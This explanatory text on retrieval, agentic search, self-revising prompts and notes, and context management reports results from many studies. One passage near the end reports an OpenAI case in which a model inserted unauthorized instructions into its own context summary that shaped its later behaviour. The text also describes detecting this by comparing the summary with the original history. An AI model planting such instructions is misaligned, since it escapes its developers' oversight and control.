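A fixed pipeline searches once, often using the customer's own words. One search may not answer a question such as "Does the manufacturer's guarantee on my kettle outlast the shop's?", which requires two documents and perhaps finding the kettle's model number first. *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text and images, found that a single piece of evidence is often not enough for complex reasoning.

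In agentic search, the model repeatedly reasons about what it still needs, writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agentic search by the model's control over when, what and how to retrieve. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) notes that this loop can use many kinds of search tool. The loop doesn't need an index, and the agents in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) searched files directly with terminal commands.

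Each round is still a small RAG call, with the same weak points. In *Tessera* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B could search up to eight times per question but averaged 2.4 searches. It answered 59.2% of the questions in FRAMES, a benchmark that requires several pieces of evidence. This rose to 64.4% when one ordinary chunk in each set of results was replaced with a unit designed to keep tables and other structured material whole. Adding a fourth ordinary chunk didn't help.

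Developers often train retrievers on questions written by people, but agents write their own queries. *Agentic-R* (2026) suggests this mismatch as one reason why retrievers built for RAG don't consistently beat general-purpose ones in agentic search. Larger collections can also make searching harder. When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) expanded its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, the accuracy of one agent using dense retrieval fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

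### Which shifts retrieval can handle

A RAG system can fail because it doesn't find the needed passage or because the model doesn't use it properly. If r is the share of questions for which the system finds the passage, overall accuracy is

accuracy = r × (accuracy with the passage) + (1 − r) × (accuracy without it)

Suppose the shop's system finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the assistant answers correctly 85% of the time with that passage and 10% without it. Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 77.5%. If the shop then opens in a new country where customers phrase their questions differently, and retrieval succeeds only 45% of the time, accuracy falls to 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 44%, although the language model has not changed. Even a model that was always right when given the right passage would reach only 50.5%. The 10% figure is plausible for a system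 like the first one, since Lewis and colleagues measured 11.8% on questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Retrieval is best suited to supplying new or changed facts. The shop can add a document about a new product, include private files that no model has trained on, or replace a policy that has changed. Unfamiliar skills are harder to supply this way. A system can retrieve a manual on customs law, but the model still has to apply it to a case, which models often failed to do in CL-bench.

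Retrieval also can't help if the retriever fails to match the question to the right document. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested nine retrievers on 30 datasets. They scored each retriever from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing relevant documents high among the first ten results. Qwen3, one of the best general-purpose retrievers, averaged 64.9 on BEIR, a broad set of search tasks, but only 22.7 on BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes reasoning, and 19.4 on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. Some of this drop reflects harder tasks, and BM25 did worse than Qwen3 on all three benchmarks.

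Training a retriever for the harder queries can make it worse at others. ReasonEmbed had the best score on BRIGHT, 37.9, but scored 48.3 on BEIR. On requests for instructions, such as "How do I…?", its score was close to zero after adjusting for the difficulty of each dataset. A shop that chose ReasonEmbed for its BRIGHT score could find that it fails on some of its customers' most ordinary questions.

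Rewording a query can also make retrieval worse. On MS MARCO, a dataset of short web queries, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the retrievers' scores by 22% to 27%. Spelling mistakes reduced the scores of the three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models by only 6% to 12%. The synonym figures may overstate the problem, because software chose the substitutes and some were odd. For example, it changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out".

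### Facts newer than the training data

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With search, seven model configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4%, not counting questions they declined to answer. The researchers always included the correct page in the search results, so these scores mostly measure how well the models used the results. But Luna also scored 93.5% with its own live web search, which was not guaranteed to return the correct page.

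The remaining errors often came from answering without opening the search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across all the models, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

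Putting the full page in the prompt removed many of these errors. On 50 sports claims, Gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the page was in its prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8b improved less: its errors fell from 16 in 49 to 8. In a different test, repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures.

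Retrieval gives less favourable results on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Many of the questions require several steps, and some came from a dataset whose writers had kept revising each question until leading models failed. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it, the best result of any model tested. Search added 23.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B but only 4.2 for Qwen3-8B, so a weak model may gain little from good tools.

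GPT-5.4's score without search also suggests that it had learned many of the answers during training. Test designers can't easily prevent this because models have different training cutoffs, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore does not guarantee that its facts are new.

Hu and colleagues investigated why the two best models failed by rerunning the failed questions with only the correct documents, then with the other search results added back. Most often, the model had retrieved the documents it needed and could answer from them alone, but conflicting documents caused it to answer incorrectly. Improving the search engine would therefore fix only some of these models' errors.

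### Retrieval or fine-tuning for new facts

The shop could also train its model on the new documents. Yang and colleagues compared the approaches on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, using three models whose training data ended before then. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | With RAG | Trained on the articles | Trained on questions and answers |
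|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

RAG more than doubled accuracy, while training on the articles added only four to seven points. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary next-token training on invented facts barely taught a model to recall them.

The last column is harder to interpret. Its models were trained on questions that one AI system wrote about the 2024 events, then tested on questions that another system wrote about the same events. They also had an extra output layer for picking one of the options, while the other models had to give the letter as text. Some of their lead may therefore come from practice with the format and with very similar questions. The experiment supports RAG over training on raw articles, but it doesn't show that question-and-answer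 training is a better way to add facts in general.

Training on new text can still teach a model facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further training on recent web pages improved answers about events after the cutoff in five of six models, though the average gain was only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models also improved slightly on older events, probably because the new pages repeated a lot of old material. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that training on many rephrasings of a text helps a model learn the text's facts and forget less of what it already knew.

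Such training must be repeated whenever the facts change, and it can damage the model's other abilities. *DKL* (2026) notes that training a chat model directly on a collection of documents makes it worse at following instructions. Its method is meant to avoid this by training a separate copy of the base model and merging the weights. Retrieval is simpler for a refund policy that may change again next month.

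### Irrelevant passages

Search results nearly always include passages that don't answer the question, and some do more harm than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question with one irrelevant passage and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − p("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

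A score near 1 means the model almost always tries to answer anyway. The researchers called passages scoring above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones.

They then tested seven models from 2024 on questions from web searches. Given only the correct passage, the models answered 78.5% to 84.1% of the questions correctly. Adding one hard distractor lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, and even the largest, with 70 billion weights, dropped by 6. Weak distractors lowered accuracy less. In one case, the correct passage linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned a false belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and a small model gave that film as its answer.

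Reranking, the usual remedy for poor search results, moves relevant passages up, but the irrelevant ones that remain near the top are those that look most like answers. Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages among the top results more distracting on average. Hu and colleagues tested reranking by topic and date with three models and four mixtures of misleading documents. Accuracy fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 4.4. But the correct documents were in the context from the start, so the test did not measure the main benefit of reranking, which is to bring in good passages from far down the list.

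The researchers also had a model judge each document for relevance and reliability and discard the bad ones. When they planted false documents with visible web addresses, this filter raised two models' scores by about 15 points but lowered the third's by 15. With ordinary misleading documents, it lowered the first two models' scores by about 3 points and raised the third's by 4.5. A developer would have to test such a filter on the model they plan to use before relying on it.

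Another remedy is to train the model to handle bad passages, although this loses the advantage of leaving its weights unchanged. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with hard distractors, where half of the questions had no correct passage. Accuracy on new questions from the same dataset rose from 40.3% to 49.4%, compared with 47.0% after training on ordinary reranked results. Most of the extra gain came from questions whose passages did not contain the answer.

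### Sufficient context and abstaining

A relevant passage may not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is some plausible answer given the information in the context. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so an outdated policy page that lists a 30-day refund period is sufficient for a question about how long customers have to get a refund.

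One advantage of this definition is that a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The researchers used the model to sort the questions in standard benchmarks and found that more than half of those in Musique came with insufficient context.

The leading models of 2024 usually answered correctly when their context contained enough information, but when it did not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Retrieval also made them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable because the retrieved text made more questions answerable, but the models also answered many questions for which the text was insufficient.

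A simple rule is to decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient. In the shop's example after the move abroad, this would cut wrong answers from 56% of all questions to about 7%, while giving up the 5.5% that the assistant gets right without the needed passage. But Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, through existing knowledge, partial clues or lucky guesses. If the shop's assistant were right 35% of the time without the passage, the rule would give up correct answers to 19% of all questions.

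They therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer only when the two together predicted an error. The share of answered questions that it got right rose by 2% to 10%, although in one case adding the check gave no improvement over using confidence alone. Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

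### When documents and training disagree

The shop's assistant learned a 30-day refund period in training, but the retrieved policy gives 14 days. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a test for it in which a model answers a question alone, then answers again with a document that contradicts its first answer, to see which version it gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of knowledge conflict from two others, contradictions between retrieved documents and inconsistent answers that a model may have learned in training.

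Experiments on whether models follow a document that contradicts their training have given very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The earlier study only swapped names in existing passages, while the later one used fluent text written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, though the two studies also used different models.

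People most need retrieval for facts that change over time, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are less likely to change a model's answer about such facts. A fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of this failure.

To look for an explanation, Walters and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer of three models favoured a footballer's new club, named on a page in the context, over the old one. In the failures of two models, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. In the third, the old club led throughout. The page had still raised support for the new club, but had not suppressed the old one enough. These results describe how the failures unfold but don't establish their cause. They also don't offer an easy fix because,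 according to research summarized in *Memory vs. Context?*, the attention heads that favour context or memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

Following the document can also be wrong. *Three Regimes* also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its trained knowledge, but 33.7% when the context contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A model should follow whichever source is more likely to be correct. For the refund period, that is the shop's current policy, since the shop sets the period and the training data is old. For the boiling point of water, a random web page deserves less trust than what the model learned from thousands of texts. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) observes that existing remedies tend to favour either the document or the model's memory in every case. Correcting one error this way risks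 causing the other.

Dates and sources help a model decide which documents to trust, and it may rely on them more than on the content. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and false documents lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The shop should therefore put an accurate date and source on every policy and remove old versions from the index where it can.

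Citations let a customer or a checking program find errors by comparing the answer with its source, though the PayPal case shows that a cited answer can still be wrong. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 attached to current ones. A program that compared each cited page with the answer could catch most of these outdated answers with few false alarms. It would miss cases like PayPal's, where the cited page is as old as the answer.

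## Revising instructions and notes from feedback

Retrieval can give the shop's assistant only what someone has already written down, like a policy. But the assistant can also learn from experience things nobody has written down, such as a quirk of the shop's payment software, while its weights stay fixed. The model attempts a task, some check shows how the attempt went, a model writes down a lesson, and software adds the lesson to the context for the next attempt.

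Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, write this loop as two steps. If Mᵢ is the text of the notes before task xᵢ, then

answer: yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

new notes: Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Gen, the generator, and Cur, the curator, can be one frozen model with two sets of instructions. Many systems also give the curator feedback on yᵢ, such as a test result or the correct answer. Developers can run the loop offline on practice tasks and freeze the notes before customers use the system. They can also run it online, updating the notes during use.

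*Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2026) compares the loop to ordinary training. The attempt corresponds to running the model on a training example, the feedback to the loss, and revising the notes to updating the weights. But ordinary training calculates each update from the loss, while a model that writes a lesson is guessing what went wrong. The results therefore depend on how good its guesses are and whether they are tested.

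### Searching for better instructions

In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues apply the loop to a system's instructions. Their program runs the system on a few practice tasks and keeps a full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. A model reads the record, looks for the part of the prompt responsible for each failure and proposes a revision. If the revised prompt scores higher on the same tasks, the program adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger validation set.

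The program then has to choose which candidate to revise next. Always taking the one with the best average can leave the search stuck on variants of a single idea. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) instead considers prompts that do best on at least one validation task. Suppose the shop has three prompts and scores them on three questions:

| Prompt | Refund question | Delivery question | Customs question | Average |
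|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

A search that always revises the prompt with the highest average score would choose B every time. GEPA drops C, which doesn't score highest on any question, then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of questions each one scores highest on. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

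GEPA can change a prompt a great deal. In a system that searches for documents in two rounds, it expanded a one-sentence prompt asking for a search query into detailed instructions, including one to search for the whole region when the first document covers only one small parish.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then changes the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO learns only from each attempt's score, whereas GEPA can also use the text of an error message. Over six tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score was 45.2 without adaptation, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GEPA used 3,936 attempts per task on average, and GRPO used 24,000. The paper also reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, but that figure includes only the attempts GEPA made before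 it found its best prompt.

GEPA added 11 to 20 points on two multi-step search tasks and one task about protecting private data, but less than five on mathematics and on following detailed instructions. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, GRPO scored 38.0 and GEPA scored 32.0. On one of the search tasks, GEPA gained 20 points and GRPO gained one, probably because the model could already do the task but had a poor description of it, which a better prompt can fix. A better prompt probably helps less when the model lacks the skill.

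### Notes that grow during use

Dynamic Cheatsheet revises its notes after each task, without access to correct answers. The curator makes its own judgment of the model's answer, then rewrites the notes to keep strategies and pieces of code that look useful. Suzgun and colleagues tried it on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a minimal prompt and 99% with the notes. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and the curator saved it for later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%.

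Game of 24 suits this method unusually well because one program solves every puzzle. Elsewhere, some of the gain came from the more detailed instructions that accompany the notes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Claude scored 23.3% with the minimal prompt, 36.7% with the new instructions and empty notes, and 50% with the notes filled in, so the notes themselves added four solved problems. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44.0%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved little or got worse. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this partly to the model producing too few correct solutions to save.

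### Context collapse and brevity bias

Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator has to rewrite all the notes after every task. This can cause what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse, in which the notes suddenly become much shorter and the agent's accuracy drops. They observed it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

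Models handle long texts better when reading than when writing. Suzgun and colleagues saw curators write that the previous content was preserved instead of reproducing it. Small losses also add up, because each rewrite starts from the last one. If a lesson has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 55% chance of surviving 60 of them.

Brevity bias is a more gradual drift towards short, general instructions. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of prompts for writing software tests, in which repeated optimization kept producing advice like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such advice fits almost any project and omits the details specific to the one being tested.

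Short prompts can still be the right choice. Zhang and colleagues accept that some question-answering tasks need only brief instructions and that Game of 24 may need only one rule. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of another optimizer and scored higher on average.

### How ACE updates its notes

Zhang and colleagues designed their own system, ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), to avoid complete rewrites. It stores the notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier, a piece of advice and two counters for how often the system marked the item as helpful or harmful. A generator attempts the task, a reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary software then merges these into the list without calling a language model.

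Suppose the shop's assistant has to refund €24.90. It calls the refund tool with the amount 24.90, and the tool returns an error because the amount must be a whole number. The assistant tries again with 24. The tool accepts this and pays the customer 24 cents, since it counts in cents. A check of the day's accounts then reports a refund of €0.24 where €24.90 was due. An ACE update might go like this:

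1. The generator's record contains both calls, the error message and the result of the accounts check. It also flags an existing item, tool-07 ("Enter amounts as they appear on the invoice"), as misleading.
2. The reflector concludes that the tool expects cents and that the assistant mistook the error message for a request to round down.
3. The curator proposes a new item, tool-18: "The refund tool takes cents. For €24.90, enter 2490, then compare the confirmed amount with the invoice."
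4. The software appends tool-18 with both counters at zero and raises the harmful counter of tool-07 from 0 to 1. Every other item stays as it was.
5. Weeks later, another refund leads the curator to propose "Give refunds in cents". Its embedding vector nearly matches that of tool-18, so the software merges the two items.

On AppWorld, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 without notes averaged 42.4 across two measures of success on each of two test sets. Notes that ACE built from practice tasks with correct solutions raised the average to 59.4. Without the correct solutions, using only the results of running the agent's code, ACE reached 57.2. Filling the context with demonstrations gave 46.0, and GEPA's instructions gave 46.4.

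Keeping the notes as separate items seems to explain much of this. When Zhang and colleagues made ACE rewrite all its notes at every step, its gain on the standard test set shrank from 17.0 points to 3.6. The drawback is that ACE's notes more than doubled the number of input tokens per task, although prompt caching recovers much of the cost.

### Learning without labels

ACE did only slightly worse on AppWorld without labels, meaning known right answers, but it still had feedback there, because an agent that calls a function wrongly receives an error message. In FiNER, a test based on financial reports, the model assigns one of 139 categories to each marked item and gets no error message if it picks the wrong one. Online ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 76.7% with labels, but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

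Zhang and colleagues also ran the test without labels on three other models:

| Model | Unadapted | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no labels | ACE, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5% | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 63.6% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet made all four models worse. ACE improved three of them, but by less than four points. On Formula, a finance test that requires calculations, ACE without labels raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 11 points. ACE may have done better there than on FiNER's categories because a model can check a calculation by redoing it.

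ACE also depends on its reflector, which Zhang and colleagues tested on FiNER by using different models in that role. ACE scored 78.3% offline when DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B as reflector and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. They then instructed a reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. With one harmful update in every five, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the unadapted model's accuracy, to 66.7%, only when the updates were harmful at every step.

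These results are reassuring about occasional bad lessons. But the undisturbed score of 78.3% comes from the version with labels, in which the normal reflector could see the correct answer to each practice question. The experiment therefore tested only the reflector's ability to explain known mistakes, which is much easier than noticing unknown ones.

Execution results are better feedback than a model's own judgment because they come from a separate source. An assistant that wrongly assumes the refund tool uses euros will probably also approve the resulting payment of 24 cents, but the accounts check will flag it. Suppose 70% of the assistant's answers are right. If it reviews its own answers and approves 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, 72% of the approved answers are right, barely more than the original 70%. If an execution test passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of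 the wrong ones, 96% of the answers that pass are right.

Agreement among several answers can partly replace labels. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model answers a question and several rewordings of it, and the method treats the majority answer as correct. The model compares an answer from the majority with the minority answer it was most confident in, then writes one rule about what to do and another about what to avoid. If all the answers differ, it writes no rules.

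In one example, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each. The right answer is 56/4 = 14 slices per person, but the mistaken solution leaves out Henry and divides by three. Under the resulting rules, the model must count everyone who takes a share. In tests on reasoning and open-ended tasks, the method did better than plain prompting and several earlier ways of adapting models during use.

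*MILES* (2026) also found agreement useful. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well on competition mathematics with notes built from answers it gave consistently as with notes built only from correct ones. One reason is that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good steps.

Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, if three independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Answers from one model also aren't independent, so a model that regularly confuses two of FiNER's categories will produce a large majority for the wrong one.

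### Independent tests

Two groups reran systems of this kind in 2026 and found the benefits much less dependable. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built ACE's notes three times in each of eleven settings, using three open models and tasks from AppWorld, online shopping and a simulated household. In the first round, the notes helped in five settings, made little difference in two and hurt in four. The best notes from that round raised success on household tasks from 74.9% to 97.5%. The worst notes in the whole study lowered success by 69.6 percentage points.

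Reordering the practice tasks could turn helpful notes into harmful ones. With Qwen3.8-27B and detailed feedback on AppWorld, the agent succeeded on 78.4% of tasks without notes, and on 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with notes from three orderings of the same practice tasks. Small gains and losses from single runs, like those on FiNER, therefore deserve some caution.

Feedback that reported only whether a task had passed or failed led the model to write a harmful rule. An AppWorld agent ends each task with a function call that can include an answer, but many tasks expect none. The model's rule was to "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". With rules like this in the context, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without such rules. The reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.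 It saw only attempts that used the rule, so it could not compare them with attempts that didn't. When the feedback listed the individual tests that had failed, the model wrote no such rule.

Pham and colleagues look for harmful lessons with a randomized experiment. They sort the lessons into eight blocks by topic and include each block in the context with probability 1/2 on every practice task. They then estimate

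effect of a block = average success with the block − average success without it

The variance of this estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of practice attempts and σ² is at most 0.25 for tasks that the agent either passes or fails. With 400 attempts, the standard error is at most about 5 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a very harmful block, but a single lesson usually has too small an effect to measure, so lessons are tested in blocks.

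The system keeps the blocks with positive effects and repeats the process for several sets of notes. It then compares the trimmed sets, the complete sets and no notes on fresh practice attempts, and uses whichever scores best. Across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, this raised average success to 66.9, compared with 55.5 for complete notes and 54.1 for none. When the agent chose which lessons to keep, the average was 53.8. The procedure needs practice tasks with a reliable measure of success.

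*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) tested two other systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank raised average success on the WebArena benchmark from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The benchmark's usual order starts with easier tasks, so the agent can collect sound lessons early. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower than it did without notes.

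Some of the notes recommended calling a programming interface (API), although the agent could use only a web browser. The researchers had told the note-writing model whether each task had succeeded, but not what the environment allowed. Describing the environment and giving more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the loss. Without notes, their agent also scored slightly higher than an older model had with ReasoningBank, so notes that helped earlier models may help newer ones less.

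A bad update can also be hard to undo. Huang and colleagues let a model search the web while it revised notes for translating English into Chokwe, a language with little training text. One update of about 200 tokens sharply reduced translation quality, and more than a hundred further steps failed to restore it. Across five such languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 31.1 on a 100-point scale with notes written without web search, but 29.7 when the model revising them could search. The average rose to 34.5 when the program kept several versions of the notes, tested them on separate examples and could return to an earlier version.

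### New tasks and other models

Lessons tend to help most on tasks like those they came from. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), tips drawn from AppWorld attempts gave larger gains on the original tasks than on new ones. They also lowered success on a group of easy tasks from 100% to 94.4%.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that lessons often improve results on similar cases but cause errors just outside the situation they fit, and that broadly worded lessons do more harm. For the shop, "The refund tool takes cents" is safer than "All payment tools take cents". The paper proposes testing each lesson on intended, borderline and old cases before saving it. Luck can also produce bad lessons. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies this by assigning random outcomes to decisions of known quality and having a model write lessons from them.

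Prompts and notes developed with one model can often work for another. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3-8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself reached 65.2. Huang and colleagues gave notes built with Gemini 2.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, rose from 0.616 to 0.662. Notes from a single line of revisions, without search or alternative versions, lowered the score to 0.601.

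Moving notes from a strong model to a weak one is harder, because the weak model also has to apply them correctly. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they tried it.

A developer might also want a different way of writing notes for each task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent revises the procedure for writing notes and another follows it to build the context. The procedure is a folder of instructions and code, which can specify how to analyse errors or which notes to select for a question. The system keeps a new context only if it beats the best earlier one on validation tasks.

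Across five fields, including law, medicine and chemistry, Meta Context Engineering improved on earlier methods by a relative 16.9% on average, so a score of 50 would become about 58. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which supports the view that neither short instructions nor long collections of advice are best in general.

### Notes within one long task

An agent that works for hours needs notes even if it has only one task, because its history outgrows the context window. Anthropic offers developers three tools for this. Compaction replaces the context with a summary. Tool-result clearing deletes old results that the agent can fetch again, but keeps a record of each call. Memory lets the agent write notes to storage outside the context and read them later, even in another session. If the shop's assistant processes 500 returns overnight, it could list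 the finished ones in a file, clear the order records it no longer needs and compact the rest.

Compaction carries much the same risk as rewriting a whole set of notes. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested compaction with simple tasks that supply up to 24 times as much text as the context window holds. In one, the agent must remember certain facts word for word. In another, it keeps a Sudoku board up to date as moves arrive. Summaries lost details or introduced false ones, and no existing method they tested performed perfectly on the set of tasks.

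Their alternative is to let the model edit its context freely. An ordinary model can only add text to the context cₜ, while a context language model can replace it with anything:

ordinary model: cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + new text

context language model: cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ)

Software copies the context into a file, the model edits the file with ordinary computer commands, and the edited version becomes the context for the next step. In the experiments, models wrote small programs to delete irrelevant search results. One model directing several other agents kept a table of their progress and updated it in place.

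Qwen3.6-27B, with a window of 32,000 tokens, managed its own context successfully without further training. It answered 59.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, about six points more than with automatic summaries, the best alternative, and used 21.5% less computation. On one of the two coding benchmarks, it only matched the summaries, though again with less computation. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse when it managed its own context, scoring 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus compared with 34.7% for summaries. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, brought both methods to about 42%.

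Written advice can also improve how a model manages its context. Shao and colleagues used a loop like GEPA's to revise a document of such advice, and accuracy on one of their simple tasks rose by up to 35.9 points. But a model that can edit its own context can also leave itself unauthorized instructions. Shao and colleagues cite a case reported by OpenAI in which a model added such instructions to its own summary, and these affected its later behaviour. Developers can find these additions by comparing the summary with the original history, if they keep that history outside the context.

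## Why performance can fall as the context grows

Retrieval, trimmed notes and summaries all keep the context short, which may seem unnecessary now that context windows are so large. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million-token window, or roughly 750,000 English words, for one of the leading models of November 2026. The shop could paste in hundreds of pages of policies, manuals and old announcements and let the model find what is relevant. Breunig recalls that many people hoped to work this way at the end of 2024, when the first million-token windows led some to declare RAG dead.

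Models often perform worse as the context grows, a problem known as context rot. An assistant can have the right policy in its context, be able to quote it, and still give the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline comes from length itself and how much from what the extra text contains.

### Attention dilution

Attention gives each token a share of a total that always adds up to one. Suppose that when the assistant answers a refund question, the token it needs ("14") has a matching score of s*, and that m other tokens, the distractors, have scores no more than Δ below it. The share of attention on the evidence is

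a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Each distractor adds at least exp(s* − Δ) to the sum, and the remaining tokens can only add more, so

a* ≤ exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + m × exp(s* − Δ)) = 1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ))

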